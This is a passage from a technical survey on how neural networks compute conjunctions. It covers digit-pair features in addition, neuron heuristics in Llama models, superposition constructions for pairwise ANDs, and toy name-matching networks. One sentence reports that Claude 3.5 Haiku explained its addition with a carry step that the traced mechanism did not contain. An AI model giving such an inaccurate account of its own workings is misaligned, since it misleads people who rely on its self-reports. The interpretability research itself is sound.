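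These studies establish that context neurons are common, which is only half of the Pythia result. Testing the other half would require holding a context neuron's activation fixed and measuring whether predictions worsen more on particular n-grams than on the same tokens elsewhere. *Lngram* (2026) instead builds the combination into a model. It adds a lookup table for short sequences and a context-controlled gate that determines how much of the retrieved information enters the residual stream. In its examples, which include "Alexander the Great", the gate tends to open when a phrase is complete. The design is useful, but it isn't evidence that ordinary transformers learn the same mechanism.

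## Pairs of digits in addition

There are only 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can run a model on all of them, whereas they can test athletes' names and German word endings only on samples. Addition also contains an obvious conjunction, since the sum ends in 5 whenever one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9.

### Reading an operand plot

An operand plot is a grid with the first number along one axis and the second along the other. Each cell stands for one problem, and its colour shows how active a neuron or feature is at the "=" sign, where the model predicts the answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses these plots for neurons, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses them for learned features.

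| Pattern | What it means | Example | Cells out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stripe parallel to an axis | One number has a particular value | The first number is 36 | 100 |
| Ten evenly spaced stripes | One number has a particular last digit | The first number ends in 6 | 1,000 |
| One diagonal line | The sum has a particular value | The sum is 95 | 96 |
| Evenly spaced diagonals | The sum has a particular last digit | The sum ends in 5 | 1,000 |
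| A lattice of points | Each number has a particular last digit | The numbers end in 6 and 9 | 100 |

The lattice is the plot of an AND gate. The diagonals for "the sum ends in 5" consist of ten such lattices, one for each ordered pair of digits that gives a 5 (0 and 5, 1 and 4, and so on).

A ReLU neuron can't produce those diagonals in one step if its input is just the sum of one vector for each number. If it is on for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, then by the four-name proof it must also be on for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint, and conclude that the model needs an intermediate step between copying the two numbers to the "=" sign and representing their sum. One solution is an AND gate for each of the 100 ordered pairs of digits, followed by one feature for each last digit that adds up its ten gates. A large MLP layer easily has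 room for 100 neurons, so addition, unlike names, doesn't require the gates to share neurons.

### From 36 + 59 to 95

Ameisen and colleagues looked for this intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. It has 30 million features, and about 235 are active on a typical token. For a given prompt, they kept the model's attention patterns fixed and calculated how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

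The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), describes two main paths for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The labels are approximate, so "near 57" and "near 60" both refer to 59.

| Stage | Last-digit path | Rough-size path |
|---|---|---|
| Input numbers | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | Near 30; near 59 |
| Number to add | Add something ending in 9 | Add something near 57 |
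| Lookup | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | Near 36 plus near 60 |
| Sum | Ends in 5 | Near 92 |

The two results together determine the answer. Any ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, include exactly one that ends in 5, so the rough path only has to be accurate to within about five. A late feature for sums that end in 95 combines the two results. No separate step has to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, although the model's explanation included that step when researchers asked how it had found the answer.

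To test these paths, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal activation and ran the rest of the real model. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the researchers advise against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough size weakened the rough-size path but left the last digit intact.

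They also suppressed the 6-and-9 lookup features directly, which spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers. We would expect this from the graph if the model still had the rough size of the sum but had lost its last digit.

### The same lookup outside sums

Lindsey and colleagues found that the 6-and-9 lookup feature is also active in many texts not written as arithmetic problems. One is a table of astronomical measurements in which each period lasts 38 or 39 minutes. When a period starts at minute 6, the feature is active and the model predicts that the period ends at minute 45. Another is a table of costs that rise by $8,970 a month, where the feature is active after $26,880. Adding about 9 thousand to 26 thousand gives a number that starts with 35.

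The most surprising case is one where the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The model has features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0, which feed into some of the same addition features it uses for 36 + 59. Replacing the 6-and-9 lookup with the 9-and-9 lookup changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

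A lookup result can also be an intermediate step. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default. But other features detect that a multiplication follows, and together with these, the 4 + 5 features contribute to the correct answer, 27. The effect of a digit-pair feature therefore depends on later features that combine it with the type of expression, whereas a "New York" neuron that promotes "Times" has a fixed output.

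The citation experiment is good evidence that the lookup's output affects the real model's prediction, but weaker evidence that the feature represents the pair of digits, because replacing "the sum ends in 5" with "the sum ends in 8" would have the same effect. The evidence for the pair comes from the operand plot. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled features from example texts alone, they mistook a 6-and-9 feature for a general "sum ends in 5" feature, and they found the mistake only from the full operand plot.

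### Neurons that follow arithmetic rules

Nikankin and colleagues had already studied addition without a transcoder. They analyzed neurons in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J as the models did addition, subtraction, multiplication and integer division with numbers up to 300.

In Llama3-8B, each of these numbers is a single token, so the model has to learn that "68" ends in 8. The first MLP layer supplies some of this information, for example through a neuron that is active for numbers ending in 8. Attention heads then copy the first number, the second number and the operator to the "=" sign. Each of the three most important heads copies one of these tokens, and blocking information from earlier tokens from reaching that token made no difference. The late MLP layers therefore receive roughly a sum of separate contributions from the three tokens, and the parallelogram constraint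 applies to such a sum.

From layer 16 on, a probe can decode the answer at the "=" sign. For each operator, Nikankin and colleagues ranked the neurons in these layers by how much the answer changed when they replaced one neuron's activation with its value from a different problem. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

They then compared each important neuron with a list of simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". For a rule that k problems satisfy, they took the k problems that activated the neuron most. The neuron matched the rule if at least 60 per cent of those problems satisfied it. For rules about the result, they first multiplied each activation by how strongly the neuron's output vector promotes the right answer. This classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 important neurons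 for each operator.

Most of these rules leave many possible answers, but several rules at once support the answer to a problem. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that satisfy that rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Problems that the model got wrong matched slightly more neurons than those it got right, but the matching neurons gave the correct answer less total support.

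### Symbols, word problems and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether the same neurons also handle word problems and Python code in Llama-3-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each operator and format, they took 200 problems that the model solved, ranked neurons on half and kept the other half for testing. They approximated every neuron's effect from gradients, then measured it exactly for the top 2,000 in each layer.

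The overlap between the three formats was greatest when the researchers kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. They then replaced all late-layer neurons outside the shared set with their average activations, leaving attention and the first 16 layers intact. For addition and subtraction, the model kept nearly all its performance when the shared set came from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer in each format. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

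A model can solve a problem in one format and fail it in another. Llama-3-8B solved 97 per cent of 2,520 multiplications when they were written as code, but 75 per cent of the same multiplications in symbols and 65 per cent as word problems. Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from a successful run in code or words into a failed run in symbols. This corrected more than 97 per cent of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication.

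They conclude that the formats use one circuit, which is sometimes in the wrong state. But many of the copied neurons directly promote the answer, so copying them may just transfer the correct answer to the failed run. This could repair the run even if it had used different neurons to compute its wrong answer. The overlap and the removal experiment are better evidence for a shared circuit.

The shared neurons also tend to follow similar rules in each format, but less consistently than the paper's conclusion suggests. For addition, 54 per cent of them received exactly the same rule types in all three formats, compared with between 20 and 25 per cent for the other operators.

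### Where are the digit-pair neurons?

The neuron studies support Anthropic's general picture, in which several partial answers combine, and they show this in the models' own neurons. But they found far fewer signs of a lookup step. The table shows how many shared neurons Naganna and colleagues assigned to some of their rule types for addition in Llama-3-8B. A neuron can belong to more than one type.

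| Rule type | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pattern in the result | 808 | 800 | 758 |
| Remainder of the result | 596 | 606 | 558 |
| Range of the result | 387 | 389 | 411 |
| Digit pattern in one number | 222 | 226 | 292 |
| Range of both numbers | 63 | 61 | 61 |
| Remainders of both numbers | 22 | 34 | 40 |

The last row is the closest to a digit-pair lookup. Nikankin and colleagues show a possible example in layer 17 of Llama3-8B. They match this neuron to pairs of numbers that both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, which means each number ends in 2 or 7.

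Part of the difference may come from the test. Consider an ideal neuron that is on only when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9, which is true of 1 per cent of problems. The rule "the first number ends in 6" applies to 10 per cent. The neuron's top 10 per cent of problems would be that 1 per cent plus an arbitrary set on which it is off, so only about 18 per cent of them would satisfy the rule. The neuron would fail "the sum ends in 5" for the same reason. A perfect digit-pair neuron would therefore go unclassified unless the list included a rule for that pair, and the published list has no rule type that combines different digits in the two numbers. However, Nikankin and colleagues inspected unclassified neurons by hand and found no clear patterns, though a clean lattice should have been easy to notice.

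The test can also mistake an OR for an AND, as a probe can, because it uses only the order of a neuron's activations.

Llama 3 may not need digit-pair neurons at all. The parallelogram constraint applies to neurons that put a threshold on one weighted sum, but Llama's gated neurons multiply two. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that models represent numbers partly through periodic components, including one that repeats every 10. Suppose that the input contains the sines and cosines of α = 2πa/10 and β = 2πb/10, where a and b are the two numbers. Then

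cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

depends only on the last digit of the sum, and is lowest when that digit is 5. Since SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, two gated neurons can compute each product exactly. Four neurons are therefore enough for the whole expression, and none of them detects a particular pair of digits. This can't explain the results for Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which have no gates, but those models got only 30 and 23 per cent of additions right.

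### Features that split or merge neurons

The other possibility is that the transcoder's lookup features are cleaner than anything in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Take an invented ReLU neuron that reads the same kind of periodic input:

ReLU(cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10) − 1.5)

The neuron outputs 0.5 for last digits 6 and 9, but it also activates when one or both digits are off by one. Its operand plot is a lattice of three-by-three blocks, each covering nine pairs of digits whose sums end in anything from 3 to 7. A transcoder could split this neuron into nine features with one pair each, or build one clean feature from several such neurons. Either way, the transcoder would make the model's lookup appear more precise than it is.

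Ameisen and colleagues report similar splitting elsewhere. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had more specific features. A cross-layer transcoder also merges units, because one feature can replace a chain of similar steps in successive layers. It can leave out a real interaction, such as features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening each other.

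The transcoder's output also differs from the MLP layers' output by a normalized error of about 22 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues add the missing part back as a fixed correction for each prompt, which makes the outputs match but doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The parallelogram constraint also applies to the 6-and-9 feature, which Lindsey and colleagues say responds to the two digits in either order. If its input were additive, its weighted sums for 36 + 59 and 39 + 56 would have the same total as those for 36 + 56 and 39 + 59. Since the feature is on for the first pair, it would also have to be on for at least one of the second pair, where both numbers end in the same digit. To be on for both orders and off for two 6s and two 9s, it needs an input in which the digits already interact. The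 earlier "add something ending in 9" features could provide this if they respond to a 9 in either number and level off when both numbers end in 9.

An experimenter could settle much of this by training a transcoder on Llama-3-8B, an open model, and comparing the transcoder's lookup features with the model's neurons on the full grid. For the digits 6 and 9, the non-linear excess would compare the 100 problems with both digits in place, the two sets of 900 with only one, and the 8,100 with neither. Calculating the excess before and after each neuron's nonlinearity would show which neurons compute the conjunction and whether the transcoder has made them look more selective than they are.

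## Computing all pairwise ANDs with few neurons

Studies of trained models leave open how many ANDs a layer could compute if it used its neurons efficiently. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lawrence Chan study this question by choosing the weights directly instead of training them. In their task, called the universal AND, the input contains m on-or-off features, of which at most s are on at once. A single layer of d ReLU neurons must make the AND of every pair of features readable as a weighted sum of neuron activations.

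A layer that solves this task can supply any two-token lookup. For the four names in the first section, the next layer could score "basketball" by adding the readings for "Michael and Jordan" and "Tim and Duncan", because the swapped names turn on neither AND. The ANDs also give the exclusive or of two features (one is on but not both), which equals x₁ + x₂ − 2 · AND(x₁, x₂).

The naive solution from the first section, which uses one gate per pair, gives exact answers even when all the features are on at once. Sharing neurons between pairs gives approximate answers and works only if s is small.

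### What counts as readable

The usual test for whether a layer represents a feature is linear separability, which requires some weighted sum of the activations to be higher whenever the feature is on than whenever it is off. Hänni and colleagues use a stricter test. A set of features is ε-linearly represented if each feature fₖ has a read-off vector rₖ such that, for every permitted input x,

|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε

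where a(x) is the vector of activations and the read-off may include a constant. The reading must therefore be within ε of 1 when the feature is on and within ε of 0 when it is off.

To see why separability is too weak, suppose two activations, a₁ and a₂, can each be any number from −1 to 1. Feature 1 is on when a₁ is positive, and feature 2 is on when a₂ is positive. Both features are separable, but feature 1 is on at a₁ = 0.001 and off at a₁ = −0.001. A ReLU layer's output changes only gradually, so it can't be nearly 1 for the first value and nearly 0 for the second, as an accurate reading of the AND would require when feature 2 is on.

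Hänni and colleagues claim more, that no layer can even make the AND separable in this example. That is incorrect, because the smaller of the two numbers is positive exactly when both features are on, and four ReLU neurons can compute it:

min(a₁, a₂) = ½ · [ReLU(a₁ + a₂) − ReLU(−a₁ − a₂) − ReLU(a₁ − a₂) − ReLU(a₂ − a₁)]

The practical objection to separability still holds. If the reading for a true AND can be barely above 0, it is of little use to a later neuron that adds it to other readings.

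When two features are ε-linear, meaning each can be read to within ε, and ε is less than ½, the ordinary gate ReLU(r₁ · a + r₂ · a − 1) gives their AND to within 2ε.

An error of ¼ requires no neurons, since (x₁ + x₂)/2 − ¼ is −0.25, 0.25 or 0.75 when neither, one or both features are on. No additive reading can do better, because its non-linear excess is 0 while that of an AND is 1. The sizes of its errors in the four cases must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one error is ¼ or more. A layer improves on additive readings only if its ε is below ¼.

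### The sparse construction

Hänni and colleagues build the layer and its read-offs in three steps:

1. For each neuron and each feature, set the input weight to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1.
3. To read the AND of features k and l, average the activations of all the neurons that have a weight of 1 on both.

A neuron is now active whenever at least two of its features are on, so a single neuron's activation is weak evidence about any particular pair. But the neurons that share features k and l mostly differ in their other features, so one more active feature affects only a fraction p of them, and averaging over these neurons reduces the error.

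Let N be the number of neurons that share k and l. Suppose that t other features are on, and that neuron i has a weight of 1 on nᵢ of them. The reading is

(1/N) · Σᵢ ReLU(xₖ + xₗ − 1 + nᵢ)

Each nᵢ averages tp, which gives the error in the three possible cases:

- **Both features on.** Each neuron outputs 1 + nᵢ instead of 1, so the average error is tp.
- **One feature on.** Each neuron outputs nᵢ instead of 0, so the average error is again tp.
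- **Both features off.** A neuron outputs nᵢ − 1 if nᵢ is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. It contributes an error only if it has two or more of the other active features. The average error is tp − 1 + (1 − p)ᵗ, or roughly t(t − 1)p²/2 when tp is small.

The errors are never negative, so the reading for a true AND is always at least 1. But this also means errors can't cancel when a later neuron adds several readings.

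### Half a million pairs from 10,000 neurons

With m = 1,000 features, d = 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1, there are 499,500 pairs, so the naive solution would need about 50 times as many neurons. Each neuron has a weight of 1 on about 100 features, so it contributes to about 4,950 pairs. Each pair shares about 10,000 × 0.1² = 100 neurons. One more active feature raises the output of about 10 of those neurons by 1, which adds about 0.1 to the reading.

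The table gives the average reading of a pair.

| Features on in total | Both of the pair on | One of the pair on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

When three features are on, only about 280 of the 10,000 neurons are active, but these are enough to distinguish the three true ANDs from nearly half a million false ones. When ten are on, the reading for a false AND can be 0.9, so readings are no longer always close to the correct value of 0 or 1.

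Each pair uses far more neurons than the three that Gurnee and colleagues show for "social security". Hänni and colleagues expect that in a network that relies heavily on superposition, few sparse features will be confined to one or a handful of neurons. In a narrower layer, each reading averages over fewer neurons. With the 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 Small layer and the same p, a pair would share only about 31. A further feature would still add 0.1 to the reading on average, but the typical variation around that average would rise from 0.03 to 0.05.

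The worst pairs do much worse than the average. Among half a million pairs, some share fewer than 60 neurons and others nearly 150. A pair can be combined with one further feature in almost 500 million ways, and a binomial estimate puts the largest error among these at about a third instead of a tenth. With three features on, a few false ANDs have readings above 0.5. Subtracting a constant from the reading would spread the error between true and false ANDs, but the worst-case error would still be above ¼, no better than with the additive reading.

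With three features on, then, this layer doesn't meet the strict definition, although its typical readings are good. It does pass the weaker test. The readings for true ANDs are always at least 1 and those for false ones stay well below that, so a cutoff of 0.9 would classify every pair correctly.

Better weights could reduce the error, but not below a certain minimum. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove that when M features share d dimensions, the largest interference in a linear read-off is at least √((M − d)/(d(M − 1))), relative to the feature's own reading. Applying this bound to the 499,500 inputs with exactly two features on gives a minimum of about 0.01.

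### What the theorem guarantees

The proof uses p = log²m/√d, so that each pair shares about log⁴m neurons and the error shrinks as d grows. For fixed s and ε and a large enough m, on the order of log⁸m/ε² neurons are enough. That number grows more slowly than any power of m, so when m is large enough, a layer can compute the ANDs of all pairs with fewer neurons than there are features.

Here, "eventually" can mean at sizes that no model has. With natural logarithms, the formula gives p = 0.48 for the example above, so each neuron would have a weight of 1 on almost half of the features. The layer would need about 228,000 neurons to bring p down to 0.1. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calculates that for a million features, log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ with logarithms to base 2. Dividing by ε² for an ε of 0.1 gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as the naive solution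 uses. These figures ignore the constant factors that the theorem leaves open, but they show that the theorem describes how the width grows and does not estimate the width of a real layer. The example with 10,000 neurons works reasonably well because its p suits a layer of that size.

The theorem also doesn't cover training. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the task and got dense circuits instead. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a network on a related task, and it learned a sparse code that resembles this one.

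### When the inputs are in superposition

So far, each feature has had its own input number. In a transformer, the layer receives a vector of D numbers that may represent more than D features. Hänni and colleagues adapt the construction by replacing each weight of 1 with the feature's direction, so a neuron's input weights become the sum of its features' directions. If the directions are nearly at right angles, the neuron's input is still roughly the number of its features that are on.

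The small overlaps add up, however. A neuron has about pm directions in its sum, and each overlaps with each of the s active features by about 1/√D, with a random sign. The total noise in the neuron's weighted sum is about

√(pms/D)

For 1,000 features in 500 dimensions, with p = 0.1 and s = 3, the noise is 0.77. The neuron has to distinguish one active feature from two, a difference of 1, so noise of this size is a serious problem.

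We can use the same formula to estimate how wide the layer must be. Let D equal d, and let p be about 1/√d, ignoring logarithms. The noise then stays below 1 only if d is larger than (ms)^(2/3). For fixed s, this rough calculation for this particular construction agrees with the paper's abstract, which gives a width of about m^(2/3). But the corresponding theorem gives a width of about √m/ε², with only a sketch of the proof. For a million features, the two rates are 10,000 and 1,000 neurons before logarithms and constants, both far smaller than the 500 billion pairs.

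Most of those pairs aren't useful in a language model. The paper's appendix describes a version that computes only a chosen list of ANDs. It gives each pair its own random set of neurons and connects each feature to the neurons for every pair that includes it. This is closer to what names require, since "Michael" has to combine with some surnames but not with every other feature.

### More features and more layers

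The construction also computes ANDs of n features if the bias is −(n − 1) and p is larger. With 1,000 features, there are 166 million triples. In the 10,000-neuron layer with p = 0.1, the three features in a triple share only about 10 neurons. Raising p to 0.215 brings this back to about 100, but each additional active feature then adds 0.2 to the reading instead of 0.1.

Any true-or-false function of a few features is a weighted sum of ANDs of different sizes, so one layer can represent many small logical circuits at once. The errors in the ANDs also add up, and the number of ANDs in the sum can grow quickly with the number of features.

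Deeper circuits need several layers, and errors would grow from one to the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert error-correction layers. A pair of ReLU neurons can clean up one reading z:

3 · [ReLU(z − 1/3) − ReLU(z − 2/3)]

This is 0 for any z below 1/3 and 1 for any z above 2/3. It would turn the 0.2 and 1.1 in the example into 0 and 1, but doing this separately for every AND would take almost a million neurons.

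The correction layer saves neurons by rounding sums of features. It assigns each feature a random set of neurons, with a weight of 1 or −1 on each. Without interference, every neuron's weighted sum would be a whole number, so rounding the actual sum to the nearest one removes any error smaller than a third. A network that alternates AND layers with correction layers, and is about m^(2/3) · s² neurons wide, can reproduce a deep circuit of width m on nearly all inputs that keep the circuit sparse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes the argument for this result as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

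### Random layers also make ANDs readable

Surprisingly, even an untrained layer with random input weights makes all pairwise ANDs ε-linearly readable if it is wide enough. This holds when the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution and every bias is 0. The required width grows as 1/ε², again ignoring logarithmic factors.

The read-off for a pair of features adds each neuron's activation if its weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts it if the signs differ. Four neurons with weights of 1 or −1 show why this works.

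| Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Output, only 1 on | Output, only 2 on | Output, both on | Read-off weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | ½ |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −½ |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| **Reading** | | **0** | **0** | **1** | |

When feature 2 is off, its weight doesn't affect a neuron's output, but the weight's sign still determines whether the read-off adds or subtracts that output. Since both signs are equally likely, the contributions cancel on average. When both features are on, the contributions no longer cancel, because the ReLU passes the large positive sum and sets the large negative one to zero.

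Other active features add some amount z to each neuron's weighted sum. At z = 1, the outputs with both features on become 3, 1, 1 and 0, and the reading falls to ½. At z = 2, they become 4, 2, 2 and 0, and the reading falls to 0. If z is large and positive, all four neurons stay in the linear part of the ReLU, where the features' effects only add. If z is large and negative, all four are off. The signal therefore comes from neurons near their threshold, and there are fewer of them when more features are active.

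A rough calculation for 10,000 random neurons and three active features gives a typical error of 0.07, comparable to that of the sparse construction. But the signal's strength depends on how many features are active. With eight others active, the signal is about a third as strong as with none. The detailed proof therefore assumes that all inputs have nearly the same length, or adds two layers that make their lengths approximately equal.

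Random layers also work better when the inputs are in superposition. A random weight matrix turns each feature's direction into a random set of weights, and these sets are nearly independent if the directions are nearly at right angles. This avoids the noise that arises when a neuron has to sum the directions of hundreds of chosen features. For fixed s, the number of features m can grow as any fixed power of d, a stronger result than either of the two rates for the sparse construction.

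### What a probe for an AND does not show

If a random layer already makes every AND readable, a successful probe for an AND doesn't show that training produced it or that later layers use it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Samuel Marks found in 2024 that probes could recover the exclusive or of arbitrary pairs of features in language models. The model wouldn't need most of these combinations, which would be readable simply because the layer is wide and nonlinear.

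The theorem reads off an AND using the signs of the actual weights. A practical probe has to learn its weights from a limited number of examples, which is harder, so it may miss an AND that is readable in principle. A probe's failure is therefore also weak evidence that the AND is absent.

Probes on whole layers are the most vulnerable to this problem because they can combine tiny signals from thousands of neurons. The single-neuron probes for two-word compounds are less vulnerable because an individual neuron in a random layer carries very little of the signal for a particular pair. A neuron that stands out for "social security" therefore probably reflects training.

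Running the same probe on a layer with shuffled or newly sampled random weights is a useful control. Google DeepMind researchers did something similar when they shuffled the MLP weights in their test of athletes' names. If the trained layer scores no better than the control, the probe's result is not specific to training. Even if it scores better, only intervening along the read-off direction can show whether the model uses the AND.

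## What small networks learn when trained on ANDs

Hänni and colleagues chose their weights by hand or drew them at random. Gradient descent may find quite different weights, and this is easiest to check in a network small enough for a person to read every weight.

### Eight famous names

A toy task from 2026 uses the names of eight athletes, including Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning and Michael Jordan. The network receives one of the eight first names and one of the eight surnames. Each name has its own input, which is 1 if the name is present and 0 otherwise. The network should output "famous" for the eight real people and "not famous" for the other 56 combinations. The four-name proof shows that no threshold on a weighted sum of the inputs can do this.

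The task's designers first solved it by hand with six neurons, using a method they call additive. Each athlete has a three-bit code, such as 111 for Babe Ruth, 101 for Peyton Manning and 000 for Michael Jordan. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 respond to the four athletes with a 1 in the first, second and third place respectively, and neurons 4, 5 and 6 respond to those with a 0 there. Each neuron has a weight of 1 on both names of each of its athletes and a bias of −1, so it acts as an AND gate for all four. Every active neuron adds 1 to the score for "famous", and the output bias is −2.5.

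| Name | Active neurons | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3, 5 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | Famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 1, 3 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | Not famous |
| Babe Jordan | None | 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 | Not famous |

A mixed name activates one fewer neuron than a real name for every place in which the two athletes' codes differ. No two athletes have the same code, so a mixed name never activates more than two neurons. Each additional bit doubles the number of athletes and requires two more neurons, so 12 neurons are enough for 64 athletes and 40 for about a million. However, the relative margin between real and mixed names shrinks. With 40 neurons, a real name activates 20 and the closest mixed name activates 19.

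The second method, which the researchers call subtractive, needs only two neurons for any number of names. Each first name has a score and its surname has the opposite score:

- Babe +1, Ruth −1
- Peyton +2, Manning −2
- Michael +3, Jordan −3

If t is the sum of the two scores, one neuron computes ReLU(t), the other computes ReLU(−t), and both lower the output for "famous". The scores of a real name cancel, so neither neuron is active. "Peyton Ruth" gives 2 − 1 = 1 and activates the first neuron, while "Babe Manning" gives 1 − 2 = −1 and activates the second. The four-name proof shows that one threshold on an additive score can't separate the real names from the mixed ones. Here the real names lie between the mixed names, and the two neurons supply the two thresholds needed to separate them.

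The researchers found the subtractive method when they trained a six-neuron network on the task. They expected it to learn the additive solution, but it learned a hybrid of the two. A couple of neurons raised the scores of famous names, while others formed pairs that lowered the scores of mismatches. A two-neuron network could learn the subtractive method alone, but it did so reliably only if the researchers started it with negative scores or helped it out of poor local solutions.

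### What the subtractive method gives up

The method is guaranteed to work only if each name belongs to one pair, but real names are often shared between pairs. Suppose we add the swimmer Michael Phelps. "Phelps" must cancel "Michael", so its score is −3, the same as for "Jordan". That causes no error yet. But if we also add the basketball player DeAndre Jordan, "DeAndre" must have a score of +3, and the network now accepts the invented "DeAndre Phelps".

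The scores also have to be precise. Adding random noise of about 10 per cent of each weight's size to every weight of the trained network was enough to lower its accuracy, though further training repaired the damage. If the eight pairs had scores from 1 to 8, this much noise would typically shift the sum for the last pair by 1.1, while the nearest mismatch is only 1 away from a match. Interference from other features in a residual stream would also shift the sum.

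The method's third weakness, and the most important for a language model, is that both neurons output 0 for every famous name. Their activations therefore don't distinguish Babe Ruth from Michael Jordan, and a later layer could not use them to look up a sport. The residual stream would still contain the first and last names, but combining them with the output "famous" would take another AND. In the additive network, the set of active neurons is a code that identifies the person. The researchers expect larger models to use the additive method for this reason, but they have not looked for it there.

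### Codes for eight pairs

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found the same two kinds of neuron in an earlier experiment on a very similar task, described in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 neurons and one output. They divided the inputs into eight random pairs, and the correct answer was "true" when both inputs in at least one pair were on. Between two and six inputs were on at a time.

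The trained weights looked random until the researchers put the paired inputs side by side and kept only the neurons with a positive output weight. The two inputs in each pair then had almost identical weights. The researchers call the neurons with positive weights from both inputs the pair's feature channel code. For example, the code for inputs 3 and 11 consists of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, while the code for inputs 9 and 13 consists of neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Each of these neurons has a negative bias, so it computes a soft version of the AND gate, and neuron 4 is in the codes of four pairs.

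The codes overlap only slightly. Inputs 3 and 11 together activate all six neurons in their code. Inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different pairs, share only neurons 0 and 4 and produce a much weaker signal. Neurons with a negative output weight then suppress this weaker signal. The two members of a pair tend to have opposite weights on these neurons, so they cancel when both are on, as in the subtractive network. Neuron 3, one of these neurons, has positive weights on inputs 3 and 4, so it strongly lowers the output when both are on.

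In both tasks, each input appears in only one pair, and the subtractive method is safe only under that condition. The balance of true and false examples in the training data also matters. Adler and colleagues mention that when 90 per cent of the examples were true, very few neurons pushed the output towards false. One should therefore not expect a language model to use the same mix of methods.

The codes are regular enough to show which inputs are paired. For each input, the researchers took the absolute values of its weights and looked for the input with the most similar pattern. Given enough training data, this recovered nearly all of the pairs without running the network. This evidence is limited, but it is stronger than a probe could give, because a probe is a separate classifier that might compute the AND itself.

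With 16 neurons and eight pairs, the network could have given each pair its own neuron. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that it didn't because there are far more solutions with overlapping codes, so gradient descent is more likely to find one of those. If they are right, a neuron that responds to several compounds is weak evidence that a model has run out of neurons.

They also tested how many ANDs a network can learn, using ANDs of four inputs chosen from 32. With 16, 32 or 64 neurons, errors began when the number of ANDs roughly equalled the number of neurons. A rough count of the positive weights explains this limit. About half of the neurons contribute positively to the output, and about half of the weights on those neurons are positive. A network with 32 neurons therefore has about 16 × 16 = 256 such weights, enough to give each of 32 ANDs two code neurons with four weights each. The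 trained networks reached this average of two code neurons per AND and then began to make errors.

Each AND would have about one such neuron by chance, since four random weights are all positive one time in 16. At the breaking point, the codes were therefore only about twice as common as in a random network. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks don't really achieve superposition, but they found that networks could handle many more ANDs when each AND had only two inputs.

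### A dense circuit for every pair

Newgas trained networks on the universal AND, mostly with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and exactly three inputs on. The 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron. A second layer of trained weights reads every AND from the neurons. Only three ANDs are true at a time, so a network that always output 0 would be right for 99.9 per cent of them. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that three groups of pairs counted equally, those with both inputs on, those with one on and those with neither on.

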